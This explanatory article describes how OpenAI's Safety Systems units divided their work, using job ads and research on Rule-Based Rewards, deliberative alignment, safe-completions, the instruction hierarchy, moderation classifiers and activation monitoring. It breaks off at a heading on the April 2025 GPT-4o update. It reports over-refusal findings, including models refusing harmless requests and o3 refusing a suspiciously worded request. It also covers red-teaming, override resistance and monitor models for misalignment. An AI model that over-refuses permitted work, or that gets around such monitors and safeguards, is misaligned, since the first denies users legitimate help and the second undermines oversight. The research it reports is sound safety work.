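# OpenAI's Safety Systems teams and how they divided the work

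## What OpenAI's web pages and job advertisements say each team did

Safety Systems is the organization within OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that works on making its models safe to release. Around 2024, OpenAI's website listed four units under Safety Systems. Human-AI Interaction wrote rules for how models should behave and studied how to use human judgment in training. Safety Reasoning Research worked on models' ability to reason about such rules and on software that checks content against them. Model Safety Research looked for ways to train models to behave safely, and Safety Engineering built infrastructure and internal tools.

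Companies train language models in roughly two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. In the second, post-training, engineers train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's judgments about which answers are better. A safety team can change the training at either stage, or it can put a separate filter around the model without changing the model itself.

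### The 2023 split

Before these units there was a trust and safety team, whose job was to keep OpenAI's models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful material. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. Woo and Palazzolo (2024), in *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*, reported that the company seemed to have given up a search of several months for a successor. Three teams took the old one's place, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short news item:

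- Safety Systems worked on the safe deployment of advanced models, which in practice meant the ones customers were using or soon would be.
- Superalignment worked on future AI that surpasses human intelligence, and on how to make such systems act as people intend.
- Preparedness assessed the most capable models for catastrophic risks.

The three teams did not start together. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a post tied to the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn, had already announced Preparedness and listed its subjects, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy themselves. Madry (2023), who headed Preparedness, sorted the teams by who does the harm in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's own systems, Superalignment with bad AIs harming people, and Preparedness with bad people using AI more generally. By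 this division, Safety Systems and Preparedness had similar work, since both dealt with human misuse. OpenAI (2023) separated them by task in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for catastrophic risks. Preparedness would measure and forecast the risks, and would call on Safety Systems and other teams to recommend ways of reducing them.

Superalignment stopped being a separate team in May 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). By 2026, OpenAI was recruiting for Preparedness under the Safety Systems heading in its job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. That summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up Preparedness. OpenAI disputes that account in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

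### Human-AI Interaction

OpenAI no longer publishes the page that listed the four units. The page's old address now leads to OpenAI's *Research and releases*, an index of 56 papers and posts with no list of teams, and no archived copy has been found. The remaining sources are job advertisements, mostly copies on the sites of job boards and venture capital firms. Only some of the copies have a posting date.

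The name Human-AI Interaction suggests research on how customers use ChatGPT. The job descriptions were about something else, and they fall into two strands.

One strand of the work was research on human feedback. In an undated and now closed advertisement, *Research Engineer, Human-AI Interaction*, OpenAI sought engineers to study when people should give a model feedback and how the model could help them do it efficiently. Their duties included building systems to collect human feedback and use it in training, designing tests of safety behavior that use human data, and studying how people and models work together on difficult material, such as controversial topics or regulated fields. OpenAI called the new hires "founding" engineers, so this strand was new when the advertisement appeared.

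The other strand of work was behavior policy, the written rules for how a model should respond to a kind of request. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* placed this work in Human-AI Interaction. The copy is dated March 20 without a year. The year was probably 2024, because OpenAI (2024) advertised a job with the same title on a board that dated it March 22. The policy writers were to "co-design policy with models and for models". They covered misinformation and how a model should respond in health contexts, and they set the criteria for judging how well a model reasons about safety and values. They also kept revising taxonomies, the categories and subcategories into which a policy sorts requests, as data came in.

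The strands of work overlapped in at least one of the research engineers' duties, which was to experiment with models that help draft instructions, rules and policies. This is presumably part of what "co-design" meant.

OpenAI's *Research Scientist, Human-AI Interaction* opening was on the Human Data team, which collaborated with Safety Systems but was not part of it. The team gathered training and evaluation data for OpenAI's models generally.

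### Safety Reasoning Research

The fullest description is of the Safety Reasoning team. The job board Rise dated its copy of OpenAI's advertisement, *Research Engineer, Safety Reasoning*, March 3, 2024. OpenAI placed the team between short-term practical projects and long-term research, and the duties include both.

The practical side was moderation. A moderation model is a classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories, and it is separate from the model that answers the user. OpenAI offered one to outside developers as its "moderation endpoint". A developer submits a piece of text, learns whether it breaks OpenAI's content policy, and can then block it. The new engineer was to build the pipeline that kept this classifier improving:

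1. Label data automatically and add to it, so that the classifier has enough examples to learn from.
2. Train the classifier, evaluate it and put it into service.
3. Run active learning, in which the classifier's least certain cases go back for labeling.
4. Keep the scores calibrated (a score of 0.8 should mean that about 80% of such items really do break the rule) and refresh the test data.

The same person would design a pipeline for red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points) and help extend moderation from text to other media. OpenAI named election misinformation as a pressing subject for the year.

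The research side concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products run on. The unit was to improve their ability to reason about human values, ethics and cultural norms, and then apply the improved models to practical safety problems. The two sides plausibly helped each other. For example, a model that can correctly apply a written policy to a case can label thousands of examples for a smaller classifier.

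An undated version of OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Safety Reasoning* listed two more kinds of project. One was policy development with democratic input, which meant drawing on the public's views about what the rules should be. The other was safety reward modeling, which meant training a model to score answers for safety, for use in reinforcement learning.

### Model Safety Research

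In an advertisement that was online by April 2024, OpenAI gave this unit's aim as "precisely implementing robust, safe behavior in AI models". According to the listed focus areas, the unit was to find out how to enforce nuanced safety policies without making the model less helpful or capable. A model that refuses every request near a sensitive subject breaks few safety rules, but it also refuses requests that the rules allow, which is called over-refusal. The unit was also to make models robust against adversaries, people who word their requests to get around the training. Its other responsibilities were privacy and security risks and trustworthiness in safety-critical domains.

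That text gives few concrete duties. OpenAI wrote only that a senior researcher would set research directions and run projects to make models safer and harder to misuse. An opening for a Research Scientist, Model Safety, from OpenAI (2024) is dated March 8. In an undated copy of *Research Scientist, Model Safety*, OpenAI described the work of Safety Systems as a whole, from detection through model training to evaluation and red-teaming. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the Preparedness Framework, describes Safety Systems much more narrowly, as the team that handles risks after a model's deployment. OpenAI's own description deserves more weight on this point, and it includes model training in the team's work.

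### Safety Engineering

The evidence is weakest for Safety Engineering, because no known advertisement dated 2024 names it. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Safety Engineering* is undated and closed. OpenAI wanted the engineer to put safety measures in place throughout a model's life, from filtering pretraining data to evaluation after training, safeguards in the deployed product and continuous monitoring.

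By 2026 OpenAI was describing the unit mainly as a builder of platforms and tools. *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* describes software to help colleagues label and inspect data, review cases where a model failed, and shorten the time between finding a safety problem and fixing it. It specifically mentions mental health and the protection of vulnerable users. OpenAI also hoped to turn some of these tools into products for outside developers.

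In mid-2024, engineers outside Safety Systems worked on at least part of the systems that enforced safety rules in OpenAI's live products. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety*, dated August 10, 2024, advertised a job on the Applied AI team, which turned models into products. The job was to build and maintain the infrastructure for content moderation and for stopping abuse. In 2026, OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* described the same duty in nearly the same words but placed it under Safety Systems.

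### Where the duties overlapped

The descriptions of two teams include policy work. Human-AI Interaction wrote rules and taxonomies. Safety Reasoning Research was to drive "rapid policy improvements" and to revise content policies together with policy researchers. The work can be distinguished by the kind of policy, since a behavior policy governs what the model replies and a content policy governs what material OpenAI permits at all. But the work overlaps, because both kinds of policy need the same decisions about what counts as harmful, and a taxonomy written for one is useful for the other.

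The units also shared an interest in whether models can reason about values and cultural norms. Human-AI Interaction defined the criteria for judging that ability, and Safety Reasoning Research tried to improve it.

Both research units were concerned with robustness. Model Safety Research wanted the answering model to resist manipulation, and Safety Reasoning Research wanted to test what it called harm prevention systems, which would include the classifiers around the model. A user who gets a forbidden answer out of ChatGPT has got past both the model and the classifiers, so the two units had reason to study the same attacks. OpenAI did not say in the advertisements whether they did so together.

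Even more teams worked on the reward. Human-AI Interaction studied which forms of human feedback help training most, Safety Reasoning Research built models that score answers for safety, and Model Safety Research presumably used the results in training.

### An illustration: a rule about health advice

The following case is invented. Suppose OpenAI decides that a model may explain what a prescription drug is for and describe its common side effects, but may not tell a person to change a prescribed dose without consulting a clinician. Going by the stated duties, the rule would travel like this:

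1. **Writing the rule (Human-AI Interaction).** Policy writers define the categories: general information, personal dosing advice, emergencies. They settle borderline cases, such as a user who has already missed a dose and asks what to do. The research strand works out which of these cases need a doctor's judgment and which a model can sort alone.
2. **Building the classifier (Safety Reasoning Research).** Engineers use a capable model to label example conversations under the new categories, train a moderation model on them and check its calibration. They then try to fool it.
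3. **Training the answering model (Model Safety Research).** Researchers train the model to follow the rule and still answer what the rule allows. A model that stops explaining side effects has learned the wrong lesson. They also test whether it keeps to the rule when a user claims to be writing a novel.
4. **Running it in the product (Safety Engineering).** Engineers connect the safeguards to ChatGPT, monitor what happens, and give the policy writers a tool for reading the failures. The failures lead to a revised rule, and the sequence starts again.

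The wording closest to the last step comes from the undated and 2026 advertisements, and the Applied AI team may have done some of that work in 2024. The steps also don't have to happen in this order, since someone training the model in step 3 may well find that the rule from step 1 is too vague to train on.

The classifier and the model have to apply the same limits, or ChatGPT will write answers that its own filter blocks. In 2024, none of the four units' stated duties clearly included keeping the two in agreement. By 2026 OpenAI was advertising for a manager to do something close to this. The *Technical Program Manager, Safety Systems Engineering* would streamline the full set of safety measures, bring research and safeguards together in ChatGPT and the interface for developers, and make sure someone monitored or resolved every risk.

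### The same wording under new labels, 2024 to 2026

Three of the four 2024 names disappear from the later advertisements, while much of their text survives.

Judging by the wording of OpenAI's job advertisements, Human-AI Interaction's policy strand became the Model Policy team. *Model Policy Manager* repeats the earlier team description almost word for word under the new name. The copy is undated, but in it OpenAI recommends its o1 System Card to applicants, so it is from September 2024 or later. The new team seems to have taken its name from a job title that already existed inside the old one. This version describes the duties more explicitly than the March text. The policy manager would sit with the research teams, and the policies would directly inform model training.

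The subjects later changed. In a copy of OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* from July 10, 2025, information hazards (knowledge that is dangerous to spread) replaced misinformation, and mental health replaced health. The current version, on OpenAI's site in 2026, lists catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety and multimodal safety (multimodal models handle images and sound as well as text), and the job is to write rules on chemistry and biology. The page gives the department as "Model Policy", although the text still begins with a paragraph about Safety Systems. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI had listed the same team under Safety Systems. The new label is weak evidence of a reorganization, since OpenAI may only have changed how it files the advertisement.

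OpenAI's 2026 advertisement *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* repeats Model Safety Research's aims, with all four focus areas unchanged, but the sentence that began with the unit's name now begins with "We". OpenAI (2024) was already using the new label on October 21, about seven months after the Model Safety opening. The 2026 version also adds duties missing from the earlier text. Researchers work on RLHF and adversarial training (training a model on attacks to help it withstand them), and they put new methods into OpenAI's core model training.

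No successor reuses Safety Reasoning Research's team description, but OpenAI's 2026 advertisement for *Researcher, Safety Oversight* lists similar duties. Both include red-teaming pipelines and research on reasoning about human values. The most telling difference is that the 2024 researcher was to refine "moderation models" that catch patterns of "misuse and abuse", while the 2026 advertisement refers to "monitor models" and "misuse and misalignment". Misalignment means a model pursuing something other than what its makers or users intend, so the later duty covers harm that starts with the model as well as harm people do with it. Safety Oversight also lists human-AI collaboration among its research areas, which is the closest match in the later advertisements to Human-AI Interaction's research strand.

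Safety Engineering kept its name, and teams appeared that had no counterpart among the four. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that looks for unsafe behavior as it first emerges in a model that has had no post-training, and tries to prevent it by choosing training data and model designs with safety in mind. The undated Safety Engineering advertisement had already included filtering that data, but a whole team for pretraining safety was new. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* advertises a job on a team that works on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, often many in a row. OpenAI's *Researcher, Multimodal Safety* advertises a job on a Chat and Multimodal Safety team.

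The work of these last two teams suggests that OpenAI changed how it divided responsibilities. In 2024 the units divided the work mostly by type of task: rules, classifiers, training and tools. Agent Safety does its own training, measurement and oversight for one kind of system, and Chat and Multimodal Safety develops its own training methods and evaluations for another. Some teams, such as Model Policy and Safety Engineering, are still organized by task, so by 2026 a rule about health advice might pass through fewer teams in some products than in others.

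Matching text makes continuity likely, but it doesn't prove that the same people moved from one team to the next. Companies copy old advertisements, and OpenAI did not always update them. Its advertisement for *Research Engineer, Safety Reasoning* still contained the phrase "As we venture into 2024" when Rise posted a copy on August 4, 2024. An advertisement is decent evidence of what OpenAI meant a new hire to do, but not of how many people a unit had, whether the unit could delay a launch, or whether anyone ever built the red-teaming pipeline in the job description.

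## Experiments on teaching models when to refuse and how to reason about rules

OpenAI's research papers are better evidence of finished work than its job advertisements are. In 2024 and 2025, its researchers published three methods for training a model to follow safety rules, each addressing a weakness in earlier training. All three deal with two opposite errors: helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Training a model to avoid one error tends to increase the other.

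Alec Helyar, Andrea Vallone and Alex Beutel co-wrote all three papers, so one continuing group of people probably developed the methods. It is harder to tell which unit they belonged to in 2024, because the author lists don't name units. One stated aim of Model Safety Research was to make a model follow detailed rules without losing helpfulness. But an advertisement for Safety Reasoning Research listed safety reward modeling, which is a fair description of the first method.

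### Rule-Based Rewards

In ordinary RLHF, the scores come from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people would prefer. This works less well for safety because the company has to pay people to label new data when the rules change, and because annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favored replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help someone in another country.

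Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most of the human labels with the judgments of another language model, the grader. They started from two sets of rules. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behavior policy gives each category a type of reply: a short refusal, a more sympathetic refusal (for self-harm, for example) or full help. The method then runs as follows:

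1. Researchers break the policies into propositions, small yes-or-no statements about a reply. Two examples are that the reply contains a short apology and that it criticizes the user's morals.
2. The grader reads a request and a reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
3. Rules rank the possible combinations. If the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a preachy one, and both rank above a reply with the forbidden material.
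4. A model writes four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. Researchers fit a weight for each proposition so that the final reward puts the replies in the right order.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the answering model on that final reward.

The reward for a reply is a sum:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

R is the ordinary reward, from a reward model trained only on judgments about helpfulness. Each φ is a number from the grader, usually the probability that one proposition is true, and each w is its weight. The fitting step adds a penalty whenever a better reply doesn't score at least one point higher than a worse one. Each type of reply has only about 20 weights, so fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People had to label only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

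Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model roughly the size of GPT-4. One had learned from helpfulness data alone, one had also learned from human feedback on safety, and one used the new rewards. People who didn't know which model had written which reply judged the results:

| Training | Replies free of disallowed content | Allowed requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
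| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Human feedback produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. Rule-Based Rewards cut that to 3% but let some unsafe replies through. Mu and colleagues combine safety and willingness to answer legitimate requests in an F1 score, an average that drops if either is low. Their method scored 97.1 and human feedback scored 91.7. However, the model with no safety data scored 95.8, also above human feedback, so a model that seldom refuses can get a high F1 score even if it is less safe.

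A harder test used 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. By the team's own measure, the model without safety data gave unsafe replies about 31% of the time. The rate was 4% with Rule-Based Rewards and 0.2% with human feedback, so human feedback was the better choice if the only goal was to prevent harmful replies.

The human-feedback model was also a second version, trained on corrected data. The first refused every allowed request in the test set because its data had too few examples of refusals marked as bad. Some of the second version's over-refusal may come from the same shortage rather than from anything inherent in human judgment.

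The judges in the table's comparison were researchers on the team, and the automated scores came from the same kind of grader that had supplied the reward. The WildChat test is a partial check on this, since the team also scored it with Llama Guard 2, a public safety classifier. Its scores ranked the three models in the same order, with 85.7%, 98.8% and 95.2% of replies rated safe. On XSTest, a public set of harmless requests that sound dangerous (such as how to "kill" a computer program), the model trained with the new method refused 0.5% of the time, and the model trained with human feedback refused 4.5% of the time.

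Mu and colleagues treated policy design as outside their work and assumed that "relevant stakeholders" had already agreed on the policies. They used a moderation model to find suitable prompts. Both details fit the 2024 division of duties, in which one unit wrote behavior policy and another built moderation models, although the paper credits neither unit.

### Deliberative alignment

With Rule-Based Rewards, only the grader has the rules. The answering model has to infer them from scores, and then it must answer a difficult request immediately. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a summary of research by Melody Guan and colleagues, attributes both harmful compliance and over-refusal to these two limits. The new method it describes was for reasoning models, starting with o1, which OpenAI had trained to write a long chain of thought before replying. The model was meant to recall the relevant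 rule in that chain of thought and apply it.

Training starts from a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety data:

1. Researchers give the model a request along with the text of the safety rules for that kind of request. The model writes its reasoning, which cites the rules, and an answer.
2. A judge model, which also has the rules, filters out the poor examples.
3. Researchers delete the rules from the input and keep the reasoning and the answer. They fine-tune the model on these examples, so it learns to produce the right rule from memory.
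4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers new requests without the rules in front of it. The judge still has them and scores the answers.

No person writes any of the example answers. People write the rules and check the results afterward.

OpenAI measured harmful compliance with StrongREJECT, a test in which users try to get a model to help with something forbidden, and over-refusal with XSTest. No model in the comparison, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, beat o1 on both tests. The comparison didn't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 was also a more capable kind of model than GPT-4o.

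Experiments that leave out one stage of training are more informative. In the introduction to the full paper, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, Guan and colleagues report in general terms that fine-tuning on reasoning that cites the rules gave the model a strong starting tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning refined that reasoning. However, *Beyond SFT* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, found that reinforcement learning improved the safety of reasoning models more consistently than fine-tuning, which could also damage their reasoning.

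*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a paper from outside OpenAI, reports that models trained this way can keep unsafe behavior from their base model, the model as it was before the safety training. A model can therefore learn to cite the rules and still sometimes act as it did before it knew them. Outsiders can't retrain o1 to repeat OpenAI's experiments, so results like these are evidence about the general method but little evidence of how well OpenAI carried it out.

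The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, praised the results but raised two objections. First, the tests used attacks designed for models that don't deliberate, so a good score doesn't show how o1 would do once attackers studied its reasoning. Second, the method teaches a model to follow a fixed set of written rules, so a good outcome also depends on the rules being right and on the model following them in the intended spirit. A model judges the outputs during training, so training could reinforce a mistake in the starting model or in the rules. Thezvi acknowledges that people check the results at the end, but this probably catches only the kinds of problem that other methods already caught.

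Guan and colleagues accept part of this. They write that advanced AI might develop goals its developers didn't intend, and they don't present deliberative alignment as a solution to that problem.

### Safe-completions

Deliberative alignment improved the model's reasoning about a request, but in OpenAI's version the model still had to either comply or refuse. That choice is awkward for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example with o3, a successor to o1. They asked o3 for the same information about pyrotechnics in two wordings. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, even though the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

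Their method scores the answer instead. Fine-tuning works much as before, except that the model now learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe-completion that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The bigger change is in reinforcement learning, where two reward models each score the reply from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 if the reply fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely breaks it, and somewhere between for minor violations. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's underlying goal in some other way. The reward is their product:

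r = h × s

A seriously unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness score, h, is low. Rule-Based Rewards added the helpfulness and safety scores, so a large enough helpfulness reward could in principle outweigh a safety penalty, and the fitted weights had to prevent this.

Even the product doesn't make safety an absolute limit, because a reply with s = 0.8 and h = 1 earns 0.8, while a fully safe reply with h = 0.7 earns 0.7. How far the model exceeds safety limits therefore depends on how much the safety model lowers the scores of borderline replies.

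OpenAI had to rewrite its rules to match. Its policy on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. It now depends on whether the reply would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would make a harmful act materially easier. A user may now get a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not a usable method. The user's intent still matters, but only when they state a clear wish to cause harm, in which case the model refuses to give even general information. Yuan and colleagues describe the policy change as part of their method, whereas the 2024 paper took its policies as given. Policy writing and training seem to have become more closely connected, at least on this project.

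Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The controlled pair was meant to differ only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways.

In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were mild. Its safe replies to malicious requests were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model refused. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 on safety by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but some of that gain may come from its being a better model.

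On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they don't measure how often a request gets a dangerous reply. On the same prompts, the two models in the controlled comparison scored equally on safety, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. For biology, the controlled comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a gain in helpfulness than of a gain in safety.

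The best answer to the objection that OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests comes from a second round of judging. Yuan and colleagues recruited outside reviewers and didn't show them the policy. Three to five people compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts on illicit behavior, using their own idea of what was safe:

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe-completions | Judged more helpful: refusal training | Judged more helpful: safe-completions |
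|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers also gave the safe-completion models the lowest safety rating less often, by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the other. OpenAI chose the prompts and hired the reviewers, but the reviewers had never seen the policy, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition of safe. They still rated about one reply in ten unsafe.

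### One request under the three methods

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into cars with keyless locks, and wants enough detail to try it on the family car. The request could come from a worried owner or from a thief. The model might give full working instructions, give a general overview with advice on protecting the car, or refuse outright. The scores below are invented.

In a hypothetical example of Rule-Based Rewards, the ordinary reward is 3 for the instructions, 2.5 for the overview and 0 for the refusal. The grader judges only whether the reply complies and whether it refuses. If the content policy puts the request in a category to refuse, complying has a weight of −4 and refusing a weight of +2. The grader is 75% sure that the overview complies, so the overview's total is 2.5 + 0.75 × (−4) = −0.5. If the request is in a category to answer, the two weights are swapped.

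| Reply | Rule-Based Rewards, category "refuse" | Rule-Based Rewards, category "comply" | Deliberative alignment, request judged disallowed | Safe-completions (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | −1 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 |
| General overview | −0.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 |
| Flat refusal | 2 | −4 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. Under Rule-Based Rewards, the request's category alone determines which response ranks first, and it is never the overview. A policy writer could add a category for requests that should get an overview, but someone would have to foresee each such case.

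A model trained with deliberative alignment can classify the request more accurately, because it can recall the rule and recognize that the user wants working detail. But if it accepts the owner's story and the judge agrees, the order in that column reverses and the full instructions score highest. With safe-completions, the overview scores highest whichever story is true, because the scores depend mainly on what the reply would let someone do.

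### Instructions, agents and context

Separate work dealt with whose instructions a model should obey. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the application developer's instructions first, the user's second, and any text from web pages or other tools last. When instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranking one or refuse. The training made the model up to 63% more robust against attempts to override its instructions, but the model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues thank OpenAI's "safety systems team" for discussions and software. This is the clearest link between any of these papers and the organization, though not to one of its units. They also thank Vallone for "product policy feedback". If that was Vallone's regular role, someone from the policy side was an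 author of all three training papers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later extended the ranking to five levels.

Safe-completions was still part of OpenAI's training work in 2026. For *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI researchers automated red-teaming through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. The defender learns to give a safe-completion or to refuse. The 2024 advertisement for Safety Reasoning had asked for a red-teaming pipeline, and GPT-Red is at least a later version of that idea. The researchers thank Beutel, as well as Boaz Barak and Mia Glaese, who both worked on deliberative alignment.

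Agents make the dual-use problem harder because the same command can be legitimate on one computer and criminal on another. Outside researchers argue in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) that an agent should base its refusals partly on the environment it is working in. Most of the models they tested were capable at security work, but refused or complied based almost entirely on the user's request. This resembles the weakness Yuan and colleagues found in o3, except that here the models act as well as answer. The researchers concede that judging by context is also difficult, because an agent has no reliable way to verify that a user has permission.

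*CyberDualEval* (2026) includes a small experiment on one of OpenAI's recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra. The model worked through 50 security tasks in phases that led toward an attack. In one version it started each phase fresh, and in the other it could see its earlier work. When it could see its earlier work, it correctly refused 3.9 percentage points less often, although seeing where a task was heading might be expected to make it refuse more. Its rate of correct compliance didn't change. The difference in refusals is small, and the researchers want more runs, tasks and models before drawing conclusions.

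They also counted refusals by the model separately from replies stopped by the provider's content filter. Only the model's refusals result directly from training the answering model, so a test that combines the two can't measure how well that training worked.

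## Evidence from deployed products: moderation, a withdrawn update and distressed users

OpenAI's content filters are older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), published that August, describes how the company built the classifier behind its moderation endpoint. The paper covers much of the work listed in the 2024 job advertisement for an engineer in Safety Reasoning, so that unit probably inherited a working system.

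### Moderation, from labeled examples to written policies

The 2022 classifier gives each text eight scores. Five cover the broad categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover especially severe material, such as sexual content involving minors. The definitions exclude some content, including sex education and hate speech quoted for commentary.

The main difficulty was that harmful text is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that the team sampled involved self-harm, so a person reading 10,000 random prompts would find about four examples. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier scored a large batch of live traffic and people labeled a mixture of random, high-scoring and uncertain samples (those with scores near 0.5).

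They compared active learning with purely random selection. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 samples and the team chose about 2,000 of them to label. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Depending on the category, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many violations, and the classifiers trained on its selections were better in every category.

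Live data also improved the classifier more than any other kind. The team measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means finding more of the rare cases with fewer false alarms. Trained on public examples alone, the classifier scored 0.063 for self-harm on real traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised that to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labeled samples from OpenAI's own products raised it to 0.621.

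Comparisons with other companies' filters are harder to interpret. OpenAI's classifier and Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, each did well on data labeled according to its own definitions. OpenAI's classifier outscored Perspective by 0.74 to 0.52 on violence in OpenAI's test data, but trailed it by 0.61 to 0.75 on threats in Jigsaw's. OpenAI's classifier also scored higher on two hate speech datasets that neither company had made.

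The paper acknowledges that an early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, and that only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English. Staff red-teamed each new version by hand. Markov and colleagues said this would not scale, and planned to build the kind of pipeline that OpenAI was still hiring for in 2024.

Any change in the rules meant relabeling and retraining. In August 2023, OpenAI described a way to use GPT-4 to speed this up:

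1. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples according to it.
2. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the disagreements and ask GPT-4 to explain its labels.
4. If an explanation shows that the wording was unclear, they rewrite the rule and run the test again.

If a rule forbids "instructions for making weapons" and GPT-4 flags a question about sharpening a kitchen knife, the experts may decide that GPT-4 made a mistake or realize that they never defined "weapon". Once the rule is clear, GPT-4 can label the classifier's training data.

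OpenAI said that this could cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. GPT-4's labels were about as good as those of lightly trained human moderators but worse than those of experienced ones. Agreement between GPT-4 and the experts also shows only that a rule is clear, not that it is good. The method was in regular use by May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) listed it among ten safety practices for the AI Seoul Summit and noted that it reduced human moderators' exposure to abusive material.

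In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight reasoning model, which anyone can download and run. A developer gives it a written policy and the text to check, and it reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. In OpenAI's tests of applying several policies correctly at once, gpt-oss-safeguard did better than GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general-purpose model.

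OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still be more accurate on a particular risk than this more flexible approach, and that reasoning about every item takes more time and computing power. For its own products, the company used small classifiers to select content for slower review by a similar internal model. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

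Policy writers gain the most from this design because their text now directly controls the filter. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI gave outside developers a set of teen safety policies already written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

A different approach uses less computing power for monitoring by reading the answering model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A simple classifier, or probe, can learn which patterns of activations go with harmful content, and it adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares ways of doing this. It recommends combining a probe with a prompt about the monitoring task if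 there is computing power to spare, because this needs fewer labeled examples. Otherwise, it recommends running the probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features.

By late 2026, OpenAI was using activation classifiers to detect and interrupt rule-breaking in real time. These classifiers are much faster than a model that reads a policy and reasons about it, but they are less flexible. They need labeled examples of each kind of violation, and a new model with different activations generally needs a new classifier. The company has also combined simple classifiers with reasoning models in LASER, a method for finding the conversations most worth using in safety tests. Active learning addressed much the same problem in 2022.

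### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

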